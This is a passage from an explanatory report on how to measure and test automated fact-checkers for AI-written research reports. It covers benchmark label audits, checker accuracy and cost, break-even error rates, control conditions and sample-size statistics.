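On the full set of 29,320 claims, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 79.51 percent, compared with 79.45 percent for the best system on the public leaderboard. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the two are effectively tied. Each claim came with a document, and the systems had to judge only whether the document supported the claim. Hobbs and Hinson switched off GauntletScore's web search for this test.

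### Specialists who missed planted errors

These scores are only as accurate as the labels they are based on, and labels for research reports are hard to get right. DeepFact (Huang et al., March 2026) measured how often specialists' labels were correct.

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three research agents wrote reports answering the questions, and the student chose the report from each agent that they felt most confident checking. The students then labelled about 40 claims per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory. When selecting these claims, the researchers favoured those that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had marked as doubtful.

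The final test set had 621 claims, including 143 whose answers the researchers already knew. They made 120 of these by altering real sentences to introduce an error. One alteration swapped the papers credited with two findings. Another changed the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 soil bacteria to one per 300. A third presented one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores as the main factor. The researchers only had to confirm that each change had made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. The other 23 were narrow claims that their cited sources supported.

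The students knew that the set contained hidden tests they had to pass to receive full pay. Even so, they labelled only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143), while someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84 percent. At most 23 of their 56 mistakes could have been on supported claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors.

The result probably comes from only five students, since there were 15 reports and each student checked three. Another group might have done noticeably better or worse. But these students were checking reports on their own questions, so general annotators are unlikely to do better.

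### Auditing an agent's arguments

The students then reviewed their labels in three more rounds. In each round, an agent checked the same claims and gave its verdicts with evidence. Where it disagreed with the current label, the student compared the arguments and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. The students did not know how good each agent was, and the researchers told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes.

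SmolAgents, a general research agent running on GPT-4.1, supplied the arguments in the first round. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, supplied them in the second round running on GPT-4.1 and in the third running on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to about 80 percent in the first round, 86 percent in the second and 90.9 percent in the third.

In the first round, the students did more than copy the agent. SmolAgents was right on about 73 percent of the hidden claims, and the students reached 80 percent, which was better than either had managed alone. The students corrected their own mistakes in 22.4 percent of cases and rejected a wrong argument in 13.3 percent. A wrong argument misled them in 2.8 percent. In another 11.2 percent, both the student and the agent were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these.

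Some of the improvement may have come from the students reviewing the claims again. The study had no comparison group that only rechecked its own labels, and the students had seen each claim several times by the final round.

The whole benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, took more than 400 expert hours. It contains 944 claims, so each took at least 25 minutes on average. The researchers' own team labelled 323 of them, which came from computer science reports. On the other 621, the test claims, the first round of labelling took about two thirds of the experts' time. The number of claims they had to review then fell to 361, 247 and 182 in later rounds. Auditing therefore added about half as much work again, and it removed roughly three quarters of the errors on the hidden claims.

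A team can reduce this work by auditing only some of the disagreements. In a simulation, reviewing a random 75 percent of them in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5 percent, close to the result of the full audit. When only 25 percent were reviewed, final accuracy was 76.2 percent.

### Comparing checkers on research reports

Huang and colleagues then scored several checkers on the audited labels. They counted inconclusive and contradictory claims together as unsupported, and they reported precision and recall for supported claims. Their figures imply that about 61 percent of the test claims were supported, which gives these approximate detection and false-alarm rates:

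| Checker | Accuracy | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per claim | Cost for 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERISCORE | 52.5% | 77% | 63% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 62% | 49% | Negligible | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | Negligible | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 42% | Negligible | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 23% | 1% | $0.18 | $54 |
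| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 57% | 11% | $0.21 | $63 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | 77% | 12% | $1.16 | $348 |
| DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |

All the checkers except the last ran on GPT-4.1. The first four rely on search snippets, and all four were less accurate than accepting every claim, which would have scored about 61 percent. They caught many errors, but only by also flagging a large share of the correct claims. SAFE detected slightly more unsupported claims than DeepFact-Eval did on the same model, but its false-alarm rate was about five times as high.

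The scoring method may explain some of those false alarms. The snippet checkers split each sentence into claims, and the researchers marked the sentence as unsupported if any claim failed. A checker that wrongly rejects each claim 10 percent of the time will reject a correct sentence with five claims about 41 percent of the time. These checkers might therefore do better on short, simple sentences.

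GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, made the opposite error, accepting almost every claim and catching fewer than a quarter of the unsupported ones. It was still more accurate than any snippet checker. A larger search budget raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy. The method mattered more than the model here. DeepFact-Eval scored 72.5 percent with Qwen3-32B, a small open model, and beat the other checkers running on GPT-4.1.

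Checking a report's 300 claims in groups of ten would cost $63, and checking them one at a time would cost $348. If 30 of the claims were false and the rates in the table held, checking in groups would catch about 17 of them and checking individually about 23. Catching those six or so additional false claims would cost an extra $285, or nearly $50 each. That could be worth paying for a medical review but is probably too much for a routine market summary. Either method would also wrongly flag about 30 true claims, which someone would have to review.

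Using the checker to evaluate a research assistant on 50 such reports would cost $3,150 to $17,400 for each version. These estimates use December 2025 list prices for an older model, so a team may now be able to get the same accuracy for less.

### Whether DeepFact-Eval had an advantage

DeepFact-Eval helped to shape the labels that it was scored on. If a student accepted a wrong verdict from it, the mistake became part of the answer key and DeepFact-Eval was scored as correct. The snippet checkers could not influence the labels in this way. DeepFact-Eval would also have benefited whenever a student made the same mistake independently, because the audit covered only disagreements.

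On the hidden claims, the students' final verdicts were still wrong 9 percent of the time. If the other labels were wrong about as often, and DeepFact-Eval made most of the same mistakes, its measured accuracy could be several points too high.

Helping to shape the labels probably doesn't explain DeepFact-Eval's whole 14-point lead over GPT-Researcher. SmolAgents also helped shape them, in the first audit round, but scored only 68.8 percent. Huang and colleagues report that no other checker they compared beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, whose answers did not depend on any checker's arguments. When they repeatedly resampled the 15 reports to allow for differences between them, the lead over GPT-Researcher ranged from about 7 to 23 points.

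The planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the errors agents make naturally. A checker that opens the right paper can see that a planted figure is wrong. One natural error was less direct. A report linked positive emotions to students' engagement, but the study it described had not separated positive emotions from negative ones. Apart from the planted errors, 27 percent of the test claims were unsupported, so the benchmark includes many natural mistakes. The researchers deliberately favoured risky claims, so 27 percent is not an estimate of how often research reports are wrong.

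To limit future bias, the researchers plan to keep testing the labels against hidden claims and to publish each version with a record of its changes. Agents will do most of the later auditing, and experts will review the benchmark again once updates have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts. These measures should reveal some later drift towards the agents' views, but they do not remove any advantage DeepFact-Eval already has in the current version.

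### Mistakes in the answer keys

Older benchmarks also contain wrong labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 of them. Four language models first judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the label, three model judges examined its reasoning, and people reviewed the 344 cases in which the reasoning seemed sound.

The reviewers found that 117 of the 344 disagreements involved examples with the wrong label, 159 involved ambiguous examples, and only 68 were clear mistakes by the model. Mislabeled examples therefore made up 6.7 percent of the whole set and ambiguous ones 9.1 percent. The true shares may be higher, because nobody reviewed the examples on which the models and the label agreed.

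One example was ambiguous because the supplied article did not explain that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United. A model with that background knowledge could reasonably accept a claim that a reader without it would reject.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of checkers. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck went from less than a point ahead of OpenAI's o1 to four points behind it.

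The problem was especially bad in AggreFact-CNN, the set of news summaries with 501 supported claims. In the sample that Seo and colleagues checked, 47 claims were labeled "unsupported" before the corrections and only 21 after. GauntletScore had its largest advantage on this dataset, where it caught 33 of the 57 claims labeled unsupported and Reader A caught 21. Some of those extra catches may therefore be claims that the article does support.

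Huang and colleagues reviewed DeepFact-Eval's apparent mistakes on three other benchmarks. Its verdict differed from the label on 29 of 188 scientific claims from SciFact. In 12 of those 29 cases, the evidence supplied with the claim did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported, but the evidence covered only common variants and suggested that a rare one might raise the risk.

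Experts then compared the arguments in the other 17 cases without knowing which side had made them. They could not settle seven and preferred the checker's argument in four of the remaining ten. The researchers applied that 40 percent share to all 17 cases and counted the 12 unjustified labels in the checker's favour, which raised its estimated accuracy from 84.6 to 94.7 percent. This estimate is generous, because a badly justified label can still be right. Counting only the four cases that the experts decided in the checker's favour gives an accuracy of about 87 percent.

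On 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, a benchmark drawn from chatbot answers, the estimate rose from 82 to 93 percent. The original labels included some obvious mistakes, such as marking as false the claim that an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. But the researchers judged these disputes themselves, and the benchmark included no reasons for its labels to compare with the checker's.

The checker disagreed with the benchmark's label on 90 of 200 claims from ExpertQA, which contains chatbot answers to questions written by experts. The researchers set aside 14 of the 90 because they could not be true or false, such as advice to narrow down a question. Experts then rechecked 30 of the other 76 without seeing the label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. ExpertQA gave no reasons for its labels, so many of the disputes are hard to settle.

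In all three reviews, the researchers rechecked only the claims on which the checker and the label disagreed, so the corrections could only raise the checker's score. A fairer audit would also recheck a random sample of the claims on which they agreed.

A benchmark can also have patterns that let a model guess the answer without checking evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues tested nine systems on climate claims from social media, the most accurate, at 62 percent, saw the claim but no evidence. The wording of the claims probably hinted at the labels. Rankings also varied widely between benchmarks. The best system on SciFact scored 0.70 there and 0.31 on the climate claims, on a measure that gives each type of verdict equal weight. A team should therefore test checkers on claims from its own reports before choosing one.

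### Testing on claims less than a day old

Benchmarks mostly contain old claims, so a checker with web search may find an article that already gives the answer. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. The paper concluded that the models needed selected background material to be reliable, even when they could reason at length and search the web.

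New claims are a harder test because there is less evidence to find. For a six-day study, Arya, Yenne and Kumar hired seven professional fact-checkers to judge 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (November 2026) compares their verdicts with those of RealTiCheck, a checker that searches news sources and uses language models to read the results.

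RealTiCheck combines evidence from several pages and lets users choose how much of that evidence must support a claim before it accepts the claim. With a threshold of 75 percent, its precision for supported claims was 0.88, so the fact-checkers disagreed with 12 percent of the claims it accepted. With a threshold of 25 percent, its F1 score for supported claims, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83. On claims where the fact-checkers all agreed, the F1 score was 0.87.

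These scores are a poor measure of how many false claims RealTiCheck caught. If 71 percent of the claims had been supported, a checker that accepted all of them would also have had an F1 score of 0.83. A newsroom that mainly wants to find false claims would need to know the share of them caught at each threshold. Raising the threshold makes the checker accept fewer claims, so it should catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

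The fact-checkers based their verdicts on the evidence available at the time, and later reporting could overturn some of them. The verdicts are therefore an uncertain measure of truth, but a realistic standard for a newsroom, which has to decide what to publish before all the evidence is in.

Arya and colleagues also found on older benchmarks that the choice of sources had a large effect on the checker's score. Using only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9 percent, using only relevant documents by 14.7 percent, and doing both by 19.1 percent. Following a simple majority of the sources often worked less well than setting a threshold.

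People who build checkers sometimes evaluate them only by reading the results. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) ran an agent overnight on 82 new photos from X and judged its work better than almost any person could produce. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez buying a video game in 2004. The agent noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, but the Xbox version did not come out until June 2005.

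Such examples are good evidence that an agent can find clues people would miss, but they don't give an error rate. Caulfield did not compare the 82 results with independent labels, and says they still need human validation. An agent can also give an impressive explanation for a wrong verdict. To estimate how often that happens, a second person could check a random sample of the photos without seeing the agent's conclusions.

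### What citation tests miss

A claim can match its cited source and still be false, as in the bridge example. Citation tests pass such claims. They also miss false statements that have no citation, including conclusions the writer drew from several sources.

One claim in SciFact is that drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder do not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The evidence supplied with the claim supports it, so a report that cited this evidence would pass a citation test. But newer studies with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker that searched the wider literature could find these studies and suggest more careful wording.

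*DeepResearchEval* tests truth more directly by searching for evidence on every checkable statement, whether or not it has a citation. It labels each statement "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown", and a system's score is the share that are "Right". The researchers applied it to 900 reports from nine commercial systems. Each system's reports averaged between 25 and 87 checkable statements, and the scores ranged from 59 to 82 percent.

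Most of the statements that lost points were rated "Unknown" because the checker had not found enough evidence to decide. Gemini and DeepSeek both scored about 76 percent, but 5 percent of Gemini's statements were "Wrong", compared with 7 percent of DeepSeek's. But Gemini's reports contained more than three times as many checkable statements, so a typical one had about four errors, compared with about two in DeepSeek's.

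This test has the same problem with labels as the others. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the checker agreed with them on 73 percent. Another expert, with help from GPT-5.2, reviewed 20 disagreements and judged the checker right in 14, though GPT-5.2 may have shared some of the checker's errors. Scores that differ by only a few points, such as Gemini's 76 percent and Qwen's 72 percent, are therefore weak evidence that one system is more accurate.

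## When a checking stage lowers the error rate, and how to test it

Users see a report after the system has acted on the checker's verdicts. Whether that report has fewer errors than the draft depends on the checker's detection and false-alarm rates, the number of errors in the draft, and how well the system corrects what the checker flags.

### The error rate after revision

Let e be the base error rate, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Let r be the share of flagged false claims that revision makes true, and d the share of flagged true claims that revision makes false.

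The checker flags e × s of all claims correctly, and the revision repairs e × s × r. The checker also wrongly flags (1 − e) × f, and the revision turns (1 − e) × f × d into new errors. Therefore:

error rate after revision = e − e × s × r + (1 − e) × f × d

As an illustration, take s = 0.75, f = 0.12, r = 0.7 and d = 0.3. The first two values are close to those of DeepFact-Eval when it checked research reports one claim at a time, while r and d are assumptions. For every 1,000 claims, the average results would be:

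| Base error rate | False claims before | Repaired | Newly false | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 105.0 | 28.8 | 123.8 |
| 10% | 100 | 52.5 | 32.4 | 79.9 |
| 6.4% | 64 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 10.5 | 35.3 | 44.8 |

The checker lowers an error rate of 20 percent to about 12.4 percent but raises one of 2 percent to about 4.5 percent. At the 2 percent rate, 1,000 claims include only 20 errors for it to find and 980 true claims it could flag by mistake.

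Repairs and new errors cancel out when e × s × r = (1 − e) × f × d, which gives:

break-even error rate = f × d / (s × r + f × d) = 0.036 / 0.561 ≈ 6.4 percent

Halving the false-alarm rate would lower the break-even point to 3.3 percent, while perfect detection would lower it only to 4.9 percent. A team with a fairly accurate generator therefore gains more from reducing false alarms than from catching every error. With the same r and d, SAFE's measured rates on research reports would give a break-even point of 24 percent.

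*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting with two combined rates: the share of wrong outputs that a step corrects (s × r here) and the share of right outputs that it corrupts (f × d). A step breaks even when its correction rate is three times its corruption rate if 75 percent of outputs start out right, or 19 times if 95 percent do. At 95 percent, a step that corrupts more than one in 19 right outputs lowers accuracy even if it corrects every wrong one.

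The formula assumes that the system changes only flagged claims and adds no new ones, but models also rewrite text they have not flagged. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model corrected 29.1 percent of its errors although it detected only 10.1 percent, while GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 percent and corrected 26.8 percent. Comparing each claim before and after revision is therefore a safer way to measure the two combined rates than estimating them from the checker's verdicts.

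### How a better generator can make a checker harmful

Suppose 20 percent of the claims a team's assistant makes are false, and adding a checker lowers that rate. A year later, the team switches to a model with a 2 percent error rate and keeps the same checker. With the illustrative rates, the checker now more than doubles the number of errors, and the team may not notice because the reports are still far more accurate than last year's.

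The detection rate may also fall, because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B judge solutions to mathematics problems without an answer key. It rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's mistakes included self-contradictions, while the stronger one tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found the same trend on school mathematics, where the share of errors that GPT-4o mini missed rose from 12 to 55 percent as the model it checked grew from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

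If the illustrative checker's detection rate fell from 75 to 45 percent, the checker would raise a base error rate of 10 percent to 10.1 percent. False alarms may also become rarer, since Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted correct answers slightly more often when they came from stronger models. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent would bring the final error rate down to 8.2 percent. To know which effect is larger, the team has to measure both rates again on the new model's reports.

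A checker that can read the sources may do less damage than one that relies on its own judgement. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) tested language models that correct speech transcripts. Across three sets of recordings, models that saw only their own draft introduced errors into 13 to 32 percent of error-free drafts. When they had the audio, they did so in 1 to 3 percent. The difference is large, although few of the drafts were error-free and some of the changes affected only spelling.

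The break-even point also applies to each kind of claim separately. Suppose 80 percent of a report's claims are well-known facts, 2 percent of which are false, and the rest are obscure figures, 26 percent of which are false. The overall error rate is 6.8 percent. Checking every claim with the illustrative checker lowers it only to 6.6 percent, while checking just the obscure figures lowers it to 4.6 percent with about a fifth of the work.

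Sorting claims this way may be hard. Reitich tried to predict where an extra model call would help on school maths problems, using features such as question length and number of sentences, and found only weak differences between groups of problems. A research assistant may have better features to use, such as whether a claim contains a figure from a single source.

### Deleting claims instead of correcting them

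A system can also delete the claims that the checker flags. If 20 of 100 claims are false, the illustrative checker flags 15 of the false claims and about 10 true ones. Deleting them leaves about 75 claims, of which 5 are false, so the error rate falls from 20 to 6.6 percent. Revision kept every claim but lowered the error rate only to 12.4 percent.

Deleting flagged claims lowers the error rate whenever the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, however accurate the generator is. It also reduces completeness, the share of the true and useful content that remains. The report loses about two true claims for every three false ones at a base error rate of 20 percent, and nearly eight true claims for each false one at 2 percent.

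At a base error rate of 2 percent, deleting flagged claims is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least eight times as much harm as leaving out a true one. That is plausible for a drug dose but unlikely for a detail in a market summary. The system could instead leave the text unchanged and show the flags to the reader, but only 11 percent of them would mark real errors.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how much a strict filter removes. Their system answers questions from retrieved documents, splits each answer into claims and scores each claim by its similarity to documents relevant to the question. It then deletes claims that score below a cut-off. They used labelled examples to set the cut-off so that a target share of answers would contain no unsupported claims.

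With a target of 95 percent, 95.8 to 97.2 percent of filtered answers met the standard, compared with 56 to 76 percent without the filter. But the filter kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims, and an empty answer counted as meeting the standard. With GPT-4o mini on one set of questions, 97 percent of answers met the standard, but only 11 percent contained any claims, and 78 percent of those answers were fully supported.

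On another set, about 87 percent of the remaining claims were supported with the loosest filter (a target of 80 percent), compared with 82 percent with the strictest (a target of 95 percent). This can happen because a claim may closely resemble a relevant document that does not support it. Each set had only 60 questions, and a language model assigned the labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

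An accuracy score therefore needs a measure of completeness alongside it. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes reporting how many answers are not empty after checking and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. For a research report, graders could list the points that a good answer must cover and count how many remain after checking.

A team can also vary the checker's threshold and plot accuracy against the number of facts kept, as *Factuality on Demand* (2026) does. That study trained a model to leave out uncertain details as it writes. At roughly 90 percent accuracy, the model's answers contained slightly more facts than those of a baseline with a similar filter. At the strictest setting, 23.6 percent of the model's answers contained only verified facts, while the baselines produced no such answers.

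### Isolating the checker

Teams often add a checker at the same time as a new model or better search, and then cannot tell which change helped. A fair test uses the same generator, instructions and questions throughout, and saves each draft before checking it. It could compare four versions:

| Version | What the system does with the draft |
|---|---|
| Plain | Delivers it unchanged |
| Checked | Checks it and revises the flagged claims |
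| Equal-compute control | Has no checker, but may spend the same amount on research or further drafts |
| Random flags | Revises the same number of claims, chosen at random |

The difference between the plain and checked versions is the total effect of adding the stage. The version with random flags shows how much of that effect comes from a second round of editing, regardless of what the checker found. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used a similar placebo in an experiment where agents debated after each saw only part of the evidence. The debate did better than a set of independent answers that took less compute, but worse than a version in which the agents received messages with mismatched content. Its advantage over the independent answers therefore can't be attributed to what the agents told each other.

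Researchers can also test the evaluation by running the system without the checking stage twice and comparing the results as if they came from different systems. The true difference is zero, so if the comparison repeatedly shows an improvement, something is wrong with the grading or the statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change, so that researchers can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

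### Giving the control the same budget

A checker adds searches and model calls, and the system might have improved just as much by using them elsewhere. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies of systems in which several agents exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, such a system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could generate several answers and combine them, for example by majority vote.

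In one of the nine studies, a single model was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7 percent. The vote also needed less computation than the debate, because it used only the answers the agents gave before the debate began.

Checking can become more accurate than majority voting, but sometimes only with much more computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a small model on competition mathematics. With a trained verifier checking its solutions, the model needed eight times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8 percent.

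Research reports need a different control because nobody can take a majority vote among 20-page texts. For free text, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends generating several independent drafts and using one more model call to choose or combine them, with the same total number of tokens. The control for a fact-checking agent should also match the number of searches the checker makes. If the checker makes 40 searches per report, the research agent in the control should get 40 extra searches before it writes.

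*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for including those searches. Messages between agents are derived from material that a single agent could read directly, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than that material does. The argument doesn't cover a checker that finds a new page, but a research agent with the same search budget might have found that page too. Only this control can show whether a separate checker was necessary.

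*PACE* lists six resources to record: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Matching all six is usually impossible, so the team should choose the important ones before it sees any results. The team can show that the checked system beats a control only if the control used at least as much of each chosen resource as the checked system did. If a control that used no more does equally well, the checked system has no advantage over using the same resources differently.

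Even when a checker lowers the error rate, each correction costs more as the generator improves. The cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval costs 21 cents a claim, or $210 for 1,000 claims. With the illustrative rates, that is about $2.80 for each net error removed when 20 percent of claims are false, and about $10 when 10 percent are. The team should also record the delay, since users may prefer a slightly less accurate report now to a better one in 20 minutes.

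### Grading the versions

The grader must be independent of the checker, or it may accept the errors that the checker missed. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reviews self-improving systems and describes several whose gains depended on which grader was used. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops a program for writing proofs, seemed to outperform a version designed by people. When the researchers removed the system's own grader from the grading panel, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08. In MASS, one model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. The system showed gains when a model judged it, but its scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that test results by running code.

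People should label a sample of claims even when a model grades the rest. They shouldn't know which version a claim came from or what the checker decided. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled subjective material, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against those labels, its F1 score rose by as much as 0.56 for some categories. A team can collect blind labels first and review disagreements afterwards, as in the DeepFact-Bench audit.

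Labellers can save time by focusing on the claims the checker edited, because the others are as accurate as before. With the illustrative checker and a base error rate of 20 percent, they would label both versions of about 246 claims in every 1,000. The sample should also include some unedited claims, to hide which ones the checker changed and to estimate how many errors it missed. The team then weights each group by its actual share of the text.

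If a model judge does most of the grading, the verdicts can depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53 to 70 percent too small in two applications, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it appeared. Averaging over several judges and sets of instructions helps, as does correcting for the judge's known errors, but grading more reports does not, because every verdict still depends on the same judge and wording.

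### Counting changes in both directions

A net score can hide how many right answers a checking stage changes to wrong ones. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions written by another model, Mistral, for 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent.

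The total number of right answers before and after checking doesn't show how many answers the checker corrected and how many it spoiled. Reitich cites an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 maths problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 may have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine wrong ones. A team could keep the corrections and work on preventing the damage in the second case, but there would be no corrections to keep in the first.

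In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report that a second look by Gemini Pro at difficult exam questions changed 10.56 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 9.32 percent from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by just over one percentage point, although nearly a fifth of the answers had switched between right and wrong. The percentages are consistent with 17 improvements and 15 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

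McNemar's test, which Stav and colleagues used, compares these two counts and ignores cases that stayed the same. Its basic statistic is:

(improved − worsened)² / (improved + worsened)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. With 24 improvements and 8 losses, the statistic is 16² / 32 = 8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 17 improvements and 15 losses, it is about 0.1. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that this basic form of the test needs fewer cases than the exact conditional form or the one with a continuity correction.

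Some apparent corrections are only changes in format. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied models that revised their own answers, which a program then extracted and scored. If the program could not find an answer in the first text but found one in the revision, the score rose even if the model had reached the same answer both times. In five tests of two very large models, changes from one readable answer to another had no net effect, yet measured accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points. A grader that extracts claims from reports could also mistake tidier text for a correction, so the team should count unreadable outputs separately.

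### How many cases the test needs

Suppose 80 percent of the plain reports pass and the team hopes that the checker will raise this to 84 percent. It wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If it grades separate batches of reports, with p₁ and p₂ as the two pass rates, each version needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

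This gives about 1,440 reports per version. At two hours each, grading all 2,880 would take 5,760 hours.

Using the same draft in both versions reduces the number greatly. Pairing removes the chance that one batch simply had easier questions, and the result then depends on how many reports change. Let b be the share that improve and c the share that get worse. *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, the plan for a dental trial, gives the standard formula for comparing two methods on the same cases:

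n = [1.96 × √(b + c) + 0.84 × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

If 6 percent of reports improve and 2 percent get worse, the team needs about 390 pairs, or 1,560 hours of grading. If 12 percent improve and 8 percent get worse, the net gain is still 4 points, but the team needs about 980 pairs. A small pilot can show which case is more realistic.

Pairing also reduces the number of claims needed in the earlier example, where a checker lowers the share of false claims from 5 to 3.3 percent. Comparing separate batches required about 2,250 claims per version. If the checker never made a true claim false and the claims were independent, about 470 paired claims would be enough.

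*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions, because it makes the estimate of their difference more precise without more data. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation from the choice of questions from variation in a model's answers to the same question. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

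Pairing helps less when the checked version is compared with the equal-compute control. The plain and checked versions can start from the same saved draft, but the control's extra research leads to a different draft. The control and the checked version then share only the question, so more of their reports will differ by chance. Testing the checker against this control will therefore usually take more questions or several reports per question.

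### Why claims from one report are not independent

If a team took its 390 pairs from ten reports with about 40 claims each, they would provide much less information than pairs from 390 unrelated claims. If the research agent misreads one source, it may get several claims wrong. If the checker then finds the right page, it may correct them all at once, as with the bridge's opening date and the length of its record.

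Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller measured their effect on the standard error for DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 points when Miller treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points, about three times as large, after accounting for questions that shared a passage. On another reading test, the increase was only 10 percent, so a team has to measure the effect on its own reports.

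A common approximation is to multiply the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per report and ρ is the correlation between results for claims in the same report. With 40 claims per report and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. The team would then need about 1,150 paired claims from 29 reports. Sampling fewer claims per report from more reports would be more efficient.

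The team can calculate a margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole reports at random from its results, keeping each report's claims together, and measuring how much the difference between versions varies. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that makes paired and clustered comparisons from ordinary evaluation results.

The team must also decide whether to weight claims or reports equally. Suppose one report has 10 false claims out of 200 and another has 4 out of 20. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 6.4 percent, while averaging the two reports' rates gives 12.5 percent. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) averages by case, so a long explanation has no more influence than a short one. That suits a product whose users each read one report. Pooling is better for estimating the total number of errors a system publishes. A checker that works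 well only on long reports could look useful when claims are pooled but nearly useless when reports are averaged, so the team should choose a measure before running the test.

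## Self-checking compared with checking by another model

The easiest checker to set up is the model that wrote the draft, because the team already runs it and only has to write a second instruction. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether self-checking finds real errors and whether a different model would find more.

### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced Self-Refine in 2023. One model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it to address the comments, repeating the last two steps until it has no more comments or reaches a limit. This improved results by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks with no fixed right answer, such as making a chat reply more engaging, but accuracy on maths word problems barely changed.

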